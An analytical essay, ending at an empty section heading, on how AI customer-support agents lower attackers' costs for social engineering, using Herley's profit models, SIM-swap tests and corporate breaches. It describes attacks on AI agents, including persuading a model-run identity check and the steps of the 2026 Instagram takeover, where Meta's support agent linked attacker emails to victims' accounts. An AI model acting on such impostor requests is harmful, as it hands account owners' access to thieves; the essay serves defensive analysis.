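# How AI Customer Support Agents Change the Economics of Social Engineering Attacks

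## Social engineering of support desks and the attacker's profit

Social engineering means getting access, money or information by deceiving whoever controls it rather than by breaking software. Attackers target customer support desks because support workers' job is to act on requests from people they cannot see. A caller who convinces a support worker that an account is theirs can get a new password, a replacement bank card or a refund without any technical skill.

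Companies increasingly give this work to AI support agents, which are language models that talk to customers and can often look up or change their accounts. Some of these systems may be easier to fool than a trained employee, and others may not. But an attacker's profit depends on costs as well as the success rate. An attack that fails 19 times in 20 can lose money if each attempt takes an hour on the phone, yet be profitable if each attempt uses only a few cents of computing. The economics of social engineering therefore depends on how much it costs to find a method that works, how much each further attempt costs, how often attempts succeed, and how much of the value of stolen access the attacker can turn into spendable money.

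### What a support desk can do for a caller

A typical bank's support desk can do quite a lot with a customer's account. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) set in an invented bank, includes instructions that require the bank's AI support agent to check identity for certain requests, including looking up balances and transactions, changing an address, phone number or email, closing an account, adding an authorised user and disputing a charge. *FraudBench* (2026), which uses the same bank to study fraud, adds card freezes, PIN changes, temporary limit increases, transfers and statement credits.

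Some support requests, such as those for a refund or a statement credit, get an attacker money or something close to it. Changing the email address on an account profits the attacker indirectly and can be worth more, because companies send password-reset links to that address. The attacker can then reset the password and lock the owner out, which is called an account takeover.

Companies help people who cannot log in because customers lose the things they log in with. *Account Recovery* (Saxe, 2021), a guide for the digital identity association IDPro, starts from the observation that users are human. They forget passwords, break phones, sell laptops with credentials still on them and lose the email addresses on which their accounts depend. A company that offered no way to recover an account would permanently lock out honest customers, and some companies do. On the discussion site Reddit,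 a user who loses their password, login devices and backup codes also loses the account.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats account recovery separately from login. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), its current standard, lets a customer recover an account by presenting a recovery code saved earlier, receiving a new code at an address on file, getting help from a contact arranged in advance, or repeating part of the original proof of identity. A provider may add its own method, such as a conversation with one of its agents, if it has analysed and documented the risk. NIST expects recovery to be less convenient than login and sometimes to involve a long wait, and it requires the provider to notify the account's owner of every recovery.

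A customer who has lost both phone and password cannot log in the normal way, so the support desk has to rely on other evidence. Saxe insists that this evidence must be at least as strong as the normal login, or recovery becomes the easy way in. He gives an example from his own family, who held shares through an online portal whose password he could never remember. Each year he got in by giving his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth, and collected the tax forms. The portal never made him reset the password or notified the account holder that someone had logged in. Saxe advises against using personal questions to recover anything of value. Honest customers forget the answers, while relatives know them and data breaches have exposed them, so a caller who gets every one right may well be a fraudster.

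### The parts of an AI support agent

An AI support agent has four main parts: a language model, the company's instructions, a set of tools and an identity check. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, lists the model's inputs during a conversation: the customer's opening message, the policy instructions, the definitions of the tools it may use, the customer's replies and the results the tools return.

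The model can reach the customer database only through tools, which are ordinary functions in the company's software, such as one that finds a card by its last four digits. The model writes a request to run a tool, the surrounding software runs it, and the result comes back as text for the model's next turn. This cycle repeats until the conversation ends. Persuasion can work because the model receives both company rules and customer messages as text, and its next action depends on both.

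Support agents vary in how many tools they have. The card-replacement agent in *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, has five. It can look up a user, find a card, request a replacement, update the delivery status, and freeze, cancel or activate a card. The bank agent in *FraudBench* has 17 tools and a library of 698 internal documents, and it must find the governing policy before it can use some of the tools.

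*FraudBench* describes identity verification as the most important control in the system, because account takeover and the misuse of stolen personal data both depend on getting past it. Verification can be built in more than one way, and the choice largely determines an attacker's costs.

A company can write the identity check into the model's instructions and have the model compare the details. The bank in *τ-Knowledge* tells the model to confirm any two of four details (date of birth, email, phone number, address), to treat a full name or user ID as insufficient, and to reveal nothing beforehand. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a model's reasoning in such a case. The customer's email and billing address matched the record, which had no phone number to compare with the one supplied. The model concluded that two matches satisfied the policy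 and went on to consider the refund. That was a reasonable reading of the rule, but the check depended on the model's interpretation, which a clever caller can try to influence.

Alternatively, a company can put the identity check in code. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) describes an agent on a utility's billing line that asks for an account number, a full name and one further detail. A verification tool compares these with the company's records and returns only whether all three match. It locks after three failures. The account tools cannot run until verification succeeds, and then they act only on the verified account, even if the model supplies a different account number. An attacker therefore can't get in by persuading the model, and has to buy or find the right details separately for each target.

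Where the check does depend on the model, the failures are familiar from call centres. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts it as a violation if an agent opens an account based on a name alone, skips a required question, gives way to an emotional appeal, accepts a false claim of authority or bends a rule under threat of a complaint. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), which deals with agents that act for an individual user, argues that deception is more serious when its target is an agent, because the result can be an executed action such as a transfer and not just a disclosure. For support desks this overstates the contrast, since human staff could always carry out such actions too, although an AI agent can now do so without them.

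### The profit condition

Most people ignore most security advice, yet most of them come to no harm. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, examined this puzzle in a series of papers between 2010 and 2014. Security analysis traditionally assumes one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who keeps trying until something works, so Alice must block every possible attack. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley pointed out that this model cannot hold for the internet as a whole, which then had some two billion users. Even if there were two million attackers, about a third as many as there were software developers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, too many for each user to have a dedicated attacker.

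So attackers must choose, and Herley assumed that those who want money choose by profit. Their average gain has to exceed their cost:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the expected gain from an attack, averaged over failures and successes, and C is the attack's total cost, including the work of finding victims and turning access into cash. The condition is obvious but useful, because C is never quite zero. Herley observed that if attacks really were free, it would be hard to explain why there is so little spam, since free spam would swamp all other traffic.

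What decides an attacker's reach is how the cost grows with the number of people attacked, N. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of targets adds very little:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

Bulk phishing emails and computer viruses work this way. In a non-scalable attack, cost rises in proportion to the number of targets:

C(N) ∝ N

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares how many people mass and targeted attacks can reach for the same money. It takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800, and assumes that the campaign just broke even. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour of minimum-wage effort on each target could reach 386 people, so the spam campaign's reach was about 900,000 times as large. Personal attention does raise the success rate, but not nearly enough to make up for this. In an experiment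 Herley cited, 72% of people fell for tailored phishing messages, 4.5 times the 16% who fell for generic ones.

An attacker who works by hand therefore needs to identify victims worth far more than the average. Wealth is concentrated enough that such victims exist, but this also means most people aren't worth attacking by hand, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. A mass attacker doesn't need to select victims. In a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), Herley summed up the mass attacker's policy: "you attack everyone as often as possible."

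Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, applied the same reasoning to security questions. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into a bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so a weakness that is real for each person can still be useless for attacking the whole population.

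Deceiving a support desk is non-scalable under Herley's definition, which covers any attack that resists full automation or takes effort for each target. He put labour-intensive social engineering in this class, citing the exploits that the former hacker Kevin Mitnick described in *The Art of Deception*. He also included attacks on backup security questions that involve researching where somebody went to school. Even the advance-fee fraud known as the Nigerian scam, which opens with a mass mailing, becomes slow manual work as soon as a victim replies.

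### Finding the few targets that pay

Herley's attacker also cannot see which targets are worth attacking. A target is viable if an attack on it would succeed and be profitable, and d is the fraction of the population that is viable. The attacker observes only hints, such as an address or an occupation. He uses them to select a share tp of the viable people (true positives) and, by mistake, a share fp of everyone else (false positives). In a population of N, he therefore attacks d · tp · N viable people and (1 − d) · fp · N people who are not viable.

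Now suppose his budget requires that at least a fraction T of his attacks succeed. When d and T are small, the requirement comes down to

tp / fp ≥ T / d

In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20. T/d is then 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500 (about 526 without the approximation), so the attacker must find observable features that are about 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. Herley calculated the same ratio at about 14.5 for mammograms and about 7.8 for the decision to remove an appendix, both of which draw on decades of work and millions of cases. Criminals have less data, and they do not share it. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, the 2014 version of the paper, adds that when the density of profitable targets falls tenfold, the attacker's return generally falls more than tenfold.

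Mallory could skip the selection and attack everyone. Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a paper of 2012, worked out when that pays. If a viable target brings a net gain G, and an attack on anyone else loses its cost C, attacking the whole population is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, attacking everyone is profitable only when the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of an attack. Otherwise the attacker must be selective, and as viable targets become rarer, his number of victims falls faster than the number of viable targets. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost and the attacker is fairly good at ranking prospects. When one person in ten is viable, his best strategy reaches 82% of the viable targets. When one person in a hundred is viable, it reaches 34%, and he ends up with about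 24 times fewer victims.

Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" argues that an absurd story about West African millions saves the scammer time. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply commits him to a long correspondence. The story puts off sceptical people before they reply, so those who do reply are more likely to fall for the scam.

In Herley's 2012 formula for attacking everyone, the density an attacker needs depends on C, the cost of each attempt. If attempts become fifty times cheaper, he can manage with a density nearly fifty times lower, or without selecting targets at all.

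### Access is not money

Herley thought that security research paid too much attention to break-ins and too little to how attackers profit from them. "Turning access into money is a lot harder than it looks," he wrote, using bank passwords as his main example. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible route, often without knowing that they are part of a fraud. A mule can complete one or two transactions before banks start reversing the payments. Because thieves have to find mules one at a time, the supply of mules limits the size of the business even when thieves have millions of passwords. Herley thought this explained anecdotal reports that stolen credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

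Other accounts were less profitable for attackers. Access to someone's social network was mostly useful for the "stuck in London" scam, also done by hand, in which the thief poses as a stranded friend and begs for money. Herley cited an estimate that this scam earned $10 million a year worldwide. He also discussed Mat Honan, a journalist whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped his devices. Honan believed he had been lucky, since they could have gone on to his bank. Herley called this "almost certainly wrong" because anyone who tried to make money from that access would probably have been disappointed.

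These figures are more than a decade old, and the price of monetisation may have changed since then, but the structure of the argument does not depend on them. A refund paid in store credit, a hijacked username and a bank transfer that may be reversed next week are each worth something to an attacker, but less than their face value.

### Taking the labour out

Herley's classification of social engineering assumes that a person has to do the talking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models change this for attackers. In their formula, which is much like Herley's, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the attack. Until recently, they observe, an attacker could treat millions of victims alike or study one carefully, but could almost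 never study many carefully because that took too many human hours. A model can read, write and adapt for a few cents, so attackers no longer have to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each one.

Carlini and colleagues tested a language model on the Enron emails, half a million messages from 150 employees of the collapsed energy company. It found over 600 passwords with more than 95% precision, while a conventional scanning tool found about half as many with just under 70%. The model cost roughly $60 to $100 to run and the conventional tool $1.50, so the better method was not necessarily more profitable. The researchers conceded that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but they expected prices to keep falling and noted that one small model already outperformed the original GPT-4 on this task at a hundredth of its price. They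 also argued that invented answers matter less to a thief than to a hospital, because a thief whose attempts fail 10% of the time for this reason loses only 10% of the takings.

Carlini and colleagues were writing about the attacker's tools, but an AI support agent changes the support desk itself. A human desk limits volume because a few hundred employees can take only so many calls, and callers wait in a queue. An AI agent can hold a great many conversations at once, at any hour, which is one of the reasons companies buy it. An attacker can now use a script to run conversations through a chat window, with no person on either side.

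AI support agents are also more uniform than human staff. Support workers differ in temperament, and a story that persuades one may irritate another. Every conversation with an AI support agent runs on the same model with the same instructions and tools, so what an attacker learns by probing it in one conversation is likely to hold in the next, for another customer's account. In Herley's terms, this removes part of the selection problem. The attacker must still guess which accounts are valuable, but the chance of deceiving the support desk varies less from target to target.

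Not every attack on an AI agent is scalable. Where code requires correct personal details, the attacker still incurs a cost for each target. Herley noted that any cost that rises in proportion to the number of targets, however small, violates his strict condition for a scalable attack. In practice, whether an attack can scale depends on the size of that cost, as a numerical example shows.

### Repeated attempts

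Cheap attempts invite repetition. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. That chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts. If a lock stops the attacker after three attempts, it is about 3%.

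Herley used the same formula to show how repetition can ruin an attacker. Suppose one attack in a thousand succeeds and pays a thousand times its cost. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 36.8% chance of finding no victim. At $20 an attack, those failures cost $20,000, and the attacker cannot tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. At 10 cents an attack, they cost $100. Cheaper attempts therefore raise the average profit and also let an attacker with little money keep going long enough to collect it.

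The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. A language model's output is usually somewhat random, so the same words can fail in one conversation and work in another, and repetition then helps roughly as much as the formula implies. But if an attempt fails because a tool in the company's software won't run, every repeat will fail the same way. In the extreme case, where all attempts succeed or fail together, a 1% chance stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. A success rate measured over many conversations with one system therefore means something different from a rate measured over one conversation with each of many systems, even if the percentages are equal.

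### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented for easy arithmetic. An attacker wants to take over accounts and sell them, and 3% of attempts succeed. A stolen account sells for $100, but monetising it costs $40, which covers finding a buyer, paying intermediaries and absorbing failed sales. Each success therefore leaves $60, so the average yield per attempt after monetisation costs is 3% of $60, or $1.80.

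The attacker can phone a human support worker, which takes $5 of labour, or open a chat with an AI support agent, which costs $0.10.

| | Phone call to a person | Chat with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 3% | 3% |
| Yield per attempt, net of monetisation | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Cost of the attempt | $5.00 | $0.10 |
| Average profit per attempt | −$3.20 | $1.70 |
| Break-even success rate | 8.3% | 0.17% |

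An attacker loses an average of $3.20 per attempt by phone and earns an average of $1.70 per attempt by chat. The break-even success rate is the cost of an attempt divided by the $60 the attacker keeps from a success, which is 8.3% by phone and 0.17% by chat. This break-even condition is equivalent to Herley's condition for attacking everyone.

The table assumes that the AI agent and the person each give way 3% of the time, but the agent could be much harder to fool. If people fall for the story in 8% of calls and the agent in 0.5% of chats, the phone attacker still loses 20 cents per attempt and the chat attacker still makes 20 cents. A company could truthfully report that its new system is sixteen times harder to fool than the staff it replaced, even though the change made an unprofitable fraud profitable.

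Suppose the attacker must first spend a fixed $2,000 probing the agent to find a method that works. At an average profit of $1.70 per attempt, the attacker recovers this cost after about 1,180 attempts, some 35 of them successful. If the company notices and closes the gap after 500 attempts, the attacker has lost $1,150. A more careful agent that cuts the success rate to 0.5% raises the break-even point to 10,000 attempts, which gives the company longer to notice the attack.

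In the same example, the attack becomes unprofitable if the agent's identity check is in code and the personal details for each target cost $2. A chat attempt then costs $2.10 and loses 30 cents. These figures are invented, so they are not evidence of what such data really costs or what attackers really pay to deceive human staff.

### What follows if the arithmetic is right

The most direct prediction is that attackers will make more attempts. When the break-even success rate falls fiftyfold, schemes that nobody would have tried by telephone become worth trying. Several works on AI and crime reach similar conclusions. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, expect lower costs and higher gains to draw in more criminals and widen the range of crimes they commit. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues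 that attackers who seek total profit across many victims can tolerate low success rates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates total attempts with and without AI by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes. The total rises with AI in most of its scenarios but falls in one about espionage by highly capable actors. These works rely on argument or modelling rather than counts of actual attempts on support desks, and they deal more with attackers who use AI than with companies that use it to answer customers.

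Attackers should also start choosing less valuable targets. At a 3% success rate and a cost of $40 to monetise each account, the phone attacker needs accounts that sell for more than $207, while the chat attacker needs only more than about $43. Ordinary customers, whom Herley thought safe because they were not worth an hour of an attacker's time, should then start to become victims. If attackers targeting AI agents still chose only the rich and famous, that would count against the prediction or suggest that something other than the cost of conversation was limiting them.

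Attackers have reason to reuse methods, because the fixed cost of finding one is large compared with the cost of each attempt. An attacker who spends $2,000 on probing needs 1,180 attempts to recover it at one company, but only about 235 at each of five if the same method works on all of them. Attackers will probably repeat a working script with small changes, share or sell it, and look for companies with similar agents.

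Reusing a method against AI support agents should expose it faster. Herley stressed that scalable attacks are highly visible, which alerts both defenders and rival criminals. An attacker who repeats a similar chat a thousand times leaves a thousand transcripts of it, and victims who lose accounts tend to complain. Methods that work on AI agents should therefore be used heavily but only for a short time. The exception would be an attacker who uses a good method rarely and only on valuable accounts. Such an attacker gives up the advantage of scale and returns to the selective attacks that Herley described in 2010.

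Monetisation should remain the main limit on the attacker's profit. In the invented example, one more chat attempt costs $1.30 on average, of which $1.20 is monetisation, so cheaper conversation can save the attacker at most 10 cents more. Herley expected mass production to push down the price of stolen goods, and the profit in the example would disappear if the price of an account fell from $100 to $43. The cost of monetisation can also fall. Carlini and colleagues describe ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, as popular partly because it is relatively cheap to turn into money, with ready-made tools for collecting the ransom. The attackers who gain most from AI support agents should be those who can get something already close to cash, such as a refund, a credit or a service they would otherwise have to buy.

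## What attacks on human support staff cost and yield

One of the few direct measurements of how often human support staff give in to a stranger comes from mobile phone companies. When a customer's SIM card fails, a support worker can move the phone number to a new card. In a fraud called a SIM swap, an attacker talks a support worker into moving a victim's number to the attacker's card, then receives the victim's calls and texts, including login codes from banks and email providers.

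### Fifty calls to phone companies

For *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020), Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton University opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers and used each account for at least a week. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service and asked for a SIM swap on every account. Following a script, they said that their service had become intermittent and that they had a new SIM card to try. They played an attacker who knew little more than the customer's name and phone number. When support staff asked for something the attacker could not know, they claimed to have forgotten it or gave a wrong answer. They persisted after a failed check but used no other persuasion tricks, and they did not ask for a manager or fake the number they were calling from.

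Of the 50 calls, 39 (78%) succeeded: all 30 to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, six of the ten to Tracfone, and three of the ten to US Mobile.

Depending on the carrier, the support workers asked for a PIN, a street address, a date of birth, the last digits of a payment card, a device's serial number, the date and amount of the last payment, or some recently dialled numbers. But a caller needed to pass only one check, even after failing several others. In 21 of the successful calls, the caller passed by giving recently dialled numbers, and in nine by giving details of the last payment. An outsider can influence both records in advance without access to the account. In the other nine successful calls, all to Tracfone and US Mobile, the support worker changed the SIM although the caller had passed no check.

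At the three large carriers, the weakness was in the procedure, so it made no difference who answered the phone. Human staff who all follow the same bad rule can therefore be as uniform as copies of one language model. At Tracfone and US Mobile, the outcome depended on the worker, which gives a refused caller a reason to call again. At US Mobile's success rate of three in ten, an attacker who called three times would succeed at least once 66% of the time, assuming that the calls are independent and nobody leaves a warning on the account. Lee and colleagues inferred that the carriers' software did not force workers to authenticate a caller before changing the account. Some workers also helped the caller. One at AT&T let the caller keep guessing a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer.

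The researchers regarded their results as a lower bound, because real attackers often know more about their victims and can be more persuasive. That is fair for the prepaid accounts they tested, but such accounts made up only about a fifth of US wireless connections. They also tried one ordinary contract account at each of the three large carriers and found hints of stronger checks, which they called very tentative. In a statement that Lee and colleagues reproduce on the study's website, Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), said that the study had found four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States to be successful. That goes further than the data allow, because the rate comes from 50 scripted calls, ten to each carrier regardless of the carrier's size.

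The researchers told the carriers about their findings in July 2019. In January 2020 T-Mobile replied that it had stopped using call logs to authenticate customers, the check that all ten successful callers there had passed. In November 2023 the FCC adopted rules that require carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any such request. The rules also address workers who give hints by requiring that staff who take calls be unable to see a customer's data until the customer has passed authentication, as HWG's *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023) explains. But in July 2024, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024), the FCC suspended the compliance deadline for all of these rules until the White House budget office had finished reviewing them, so carriers did not yet have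 to comply five years after the test calls.

### Why cheap SIM swaps did not reach everyone

If each phone call costs $5, the hypothetical price used earlier, a 78% success rate means that each hijacked number costs about $6.40. An attacker who could make $60 from each hijacked number would profit by about $42 per call on average, and would have a strong incentive to target as many people as possible.

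Most phone numbers are not worth $60 to a thief. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that used text messages for login and found 17 where a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account. On 83, the recommended or compulsory settings left an account open to an attacker who had both the phone number and the password. So the attacker must first find someone with a valuable account at a vulnerable website, and often buy or steal a password too. Each swap uses up a SIM card and cuts off the victim's phone service, so the attacker has to find and empty the accounts before the victim complains. The thefts that made SIM swapping notorious were of cryptocurrency and social media accounts, where a single victim could be valuable enough to justify the effort.

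By these figures, most of the expense and trouble of attacking human support staff came from the work before and after the call, not from fooling the person who answered. Much of that work would remain if an AI agent answered the phone.

### Impersonating employees

Attackers gain much more from resetting the password of a big company's employee. Companies run help desks for their own staff, often through contractors, and these desks also reset passwords.

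Clorox, the American cleaning products maker, had used the IT services company Cognizant to run its help desk since 2013. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant in a California court over a cyberattack in August 2023. According to the complaint, as summarised in Information Age's *Clorox sues IT firm Cognizant over $580m hack*, the attacker phoned the help desk five times in one day. On the first call, a Cognizant worker reset an employee's password and second login factor without checking who was calling. On later calls, the attacker got more resets, had the phone number on the account changed, and then did much the same with a second employee's account.

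The complaint includes three partial transcripts. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one in which the caller says they have no password and the support worker answers, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" If the transcripts are representative, the attack required a telephone, the names of two employees and part of a working day.

Cognizant disputes its responsibility. It told Infosecurity Magazine that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and that it had performed these reasonably, and it called Clorox's own security inept (*Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack*). Clorox's lawyer says that recordings of all the calls exist, but an outside expert told Reuters that one would need the full transcripts to judge. The case is still at an early stage. In March 2026, a judge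 dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit go ahead (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) suffered a similar intrusion in 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, described it to members of parliament that July, in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on 17 April through what Norman called "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person and supplying that person's details. The entry involved a third party, which Norman did not name. M&S discovered the intruders two days later and heard from them only after about a week. It gave the police full details of the entry but has not published how many calls or messages the attackers needed.

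Norman insisted that the M&S attackers "didn't just rock up" and ask for a new password. But a company that has just lost a lot of money has an interest in calling its attackers sophisticated, just as Clorox has an interest in calling Cognizant's failure basic. Neither description establishes how much skill such an attack takes, though the M&S attackers did at least have to research the person they were imitating.

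Norman also told the MPs that some 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. This picture of a tireless attacker fits a large company much better than the internet as a whole, for which Herley had rejected it because there are too few attackers to target everyone. If one worker in a thousand would give in and each approach cost $5, the attacker would spend $5,000 on average before succeeding, which is very little next to a possible ransom. This estimate leaves out the risk that somebody at M&S notices several hundred failed approaches.

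### Paying support staff instead of deceiving them

In May 2025, Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that attackers had paid, rather than tricked, several support contractors or employees outside the United States to copy customer records from their work systems. The records included names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents and partly masked bank account numbers, but no passwords. Coinbase told the attorney general of Maine that 69,461 customers were affected.

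The bribes bought only customer data for a second round of social engineering, in which the attackers planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. The attackers also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the data private, or about $288 per affected customer. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction.

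This account comes from Coinbase itself, which did not say how large the bribes were. It said that in earlier months it had used monitoring to catch staff viewing records without a business reason, and had dismissed them. A bribed worker can copy thousands of records at almost no extra cost per record, so bribery scales better than phone calls. But the access lasts only until the employer notices, and then the attacker has to find and pay someone new.

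### Losses and gains

News reports usually measure these attacks by what they cost the victim. Clorox is claiming $380 million. About $50 million of that went on repairing the damage, and most of the rest is business that Clorox says it lost because it couldn't ship its products. Its shares had fallen 20% by early October 2023 (Compoli, 2023, *A cyberattack on Clorox has investors so worried that shares have tumbled*). M&S estimated its lost profit at about £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. It expected to recover as much as half of that (TheIndustry.fashion, 2025, *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear*). Coinbase estimated that the attack on it would cost $180 million to $400 million.

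Hardly any of this money went to the attackers, who do not profit from a company's lost sales or a fall in its share price. M&S lost roughly £10 million in profit for every week that it could not sell online, and part of the disruption came from shutting down its own systems to keep the intruders from spreading. Insurance later shifts some of the loss to insurers. Clorox's 2026 results show a net benefit from the cyberattack of 42 cents a share for the 2025 financial year, because insurance payments that year exceeded the remaining costs.

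How much the attackers made is mostly unknown. Norman refused to say whether M&S had paid a ransom, and the published accounts of the Clorox case give no figure for the attackers' gains. Coinbase voluntarily repaid customers who had sent money to the thieves, and those repayments should be close to what the thieves received, but the company gave only a total that also includes the cost of repairs.

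Norman's evidence also suggests why an attack can cause a large loss without earning a large ransom. A victim deciding whether to pay should consider only the harm that payment would still prevent. Norman said that by the time the attackers contacted M&S, the damage "had substantially been done", and the company would have to rebuild its systems whether it paid or not. Perhaps all the attackers could still sell was a promise not to publish stolen data. M&S believed that whoever began the attack was working with DragonForce, a separate ransomware operation, so the attackers may also have had to share any payment.

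The $380 million and £300 million figures are therefore the wrong ones for estimating yield, and using them would make almost any attack on a support desk look well worth attempting. We can conclude only that attackers thought the expected gain was worth five phone calls to Cognizant, some research on an M&S worker and an unknown sum in bribes.

### Which costs limit repetition

Labour and waiting time both rise in proportion to the number of calls. Neither the Princeton study nor the reports on the corporate cases include how long the callers waited. But the five calls to Cognizant all took place within a single day, so waiting cannot have been much of a deterrent at that desk. It would be a deterrent to attacking a thousand accounts, because at half an hour per attempt, including the wait, one person would need about three months of full-time work.

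Language and accent limit how many people can make these calls. An attacker in another country may write good English and still sound wrong to a help desk that expects an employee from California. CPO Magazine attributes part of the success of Scattered Spider, the loose criminal group widely blamed for the attacks on Clorox and M&S, to its use of native English speakers in the United States and Britain. It also says the Clorox calls seem to have required little skill. Fluency adds no cost per call, but a gang that wants to make ten times as many calls has to recruit more fluent callers, and each recruit is another person who could be caught or talk to the police.

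The risk of being recorded or remembered also grows with repetition. Each call adds another sample of the same voice, and a support worker who hears the same story twice in a week may become suspicious. In the Clorox case, the attacker allegedly called the same desk five times in one day and was not stopped in time. The calls were recorded, but the recordings became useful only two years later, as evidence in a lawsuit. A recording deters a caller only if someone listens to it soon or the caller expects the police to. It probably deters someone planning a thousand small frauds more than someone planning one large one, because each call adds a chance of being identified for a modest return.

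With bribery, by contrast, the attacker pays mainly to recruit an insider and can then ask for many records. The supply of workers willing to risk their jobs and the employer's monitoring limit these attacks.

Labour, waiting time and the attacker's accent hold back small frauds most, and all three obstacles nearly disappear when the attacker or a script can type to an AI support agent. The company can still record the conversation, although a chat transcript doesn't capture the attacker's voice. Bribery becomes harder because nobody can pay a language model to copy files, but attackers can still try to bribe employees who can read the customer database.

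### Whether AI created the problem

The Princeton calls, the Clorox transcripts and an official test at the US tax agency are together good evidence that employees were easy to deceive well before companies installed AI support agents. *Asking for Passwords* (Schneier, 2007) relays the results of the tax agency test, in which 61 of 102 employees agreed to give a caller their user name and change their password to one the caller suggested. Those employees did not work on a support desk, but their job gave them access to tax records. Where the prize was large, attacking a human desk already took little work by comparison, so replacing its staff with software saves the attacker a few hours at most.

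However, the corporate cases are weaker evidence than the test calls. The attacks on Clorox, M&S and Coinbase became known because they succeeded and did enormous damage. Nobody has counted the calls on which a help desk worker refused and the attacker gave up, so these cases don't show how often such attacks succeed.

The reply also leaves out small prizes, where the arithmetic changes most. The 2026 takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support tool are a better test of that change. At a hypothetical 10 cents per chat, if attacks on an AI agent succeeded only 1.6% of the time, each success would cost the attacker about as much as one against the phone companies in the Princeton study at $5 per call.

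## The 2026 Instagram account takeovers through Meta's AI support tool

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support agent to send password resets to their own email addresses. Meta, which owns Instagram, had to report the misuse to state attorneys general. Its filings make it possible to estimate how fast the attackers worked and roughly what each account cost them.

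### From launch to shutdown

Meta began testing the agent on Facebook in late 2025. *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (Meta, 2025) described this test, as well as account recovery software that recognised a user's familiar devices and locations. Meta released the agent generally on 19 March 2026, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish" at any hour, with replies typically in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). The agent could reset passwords and update profile settings, at first only within Facebook. Meta had also begun using it to help people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with "select cases" in the United States and Canada.

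Koebler (2026) described the attack in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, a report for the technology news site 404 Media based on videos and screenshots that attackers had shared on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the account's owner. He then started a password reset, opened a chat with the agent, gave the victim's username and asked the agent to link a new email address. The agent sent a code to that address, and entering it let the attacker choose a new password.

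The code proved only that the attacker could read messages sent to the address he had just supplied. It made the exchange look like a security check without verifying who owned the Instagram account.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the tool High Touch Support. Meta says it discovered the misuse on 31 May, disabled the tool the same day and cancelled the reset links already sent. It then required a security check for every account that might be affected. The company's filing in Maine, listed in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), dates the start of the breach to 17 April and reports that it affected 20,225 people.

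### How many accounts, and where

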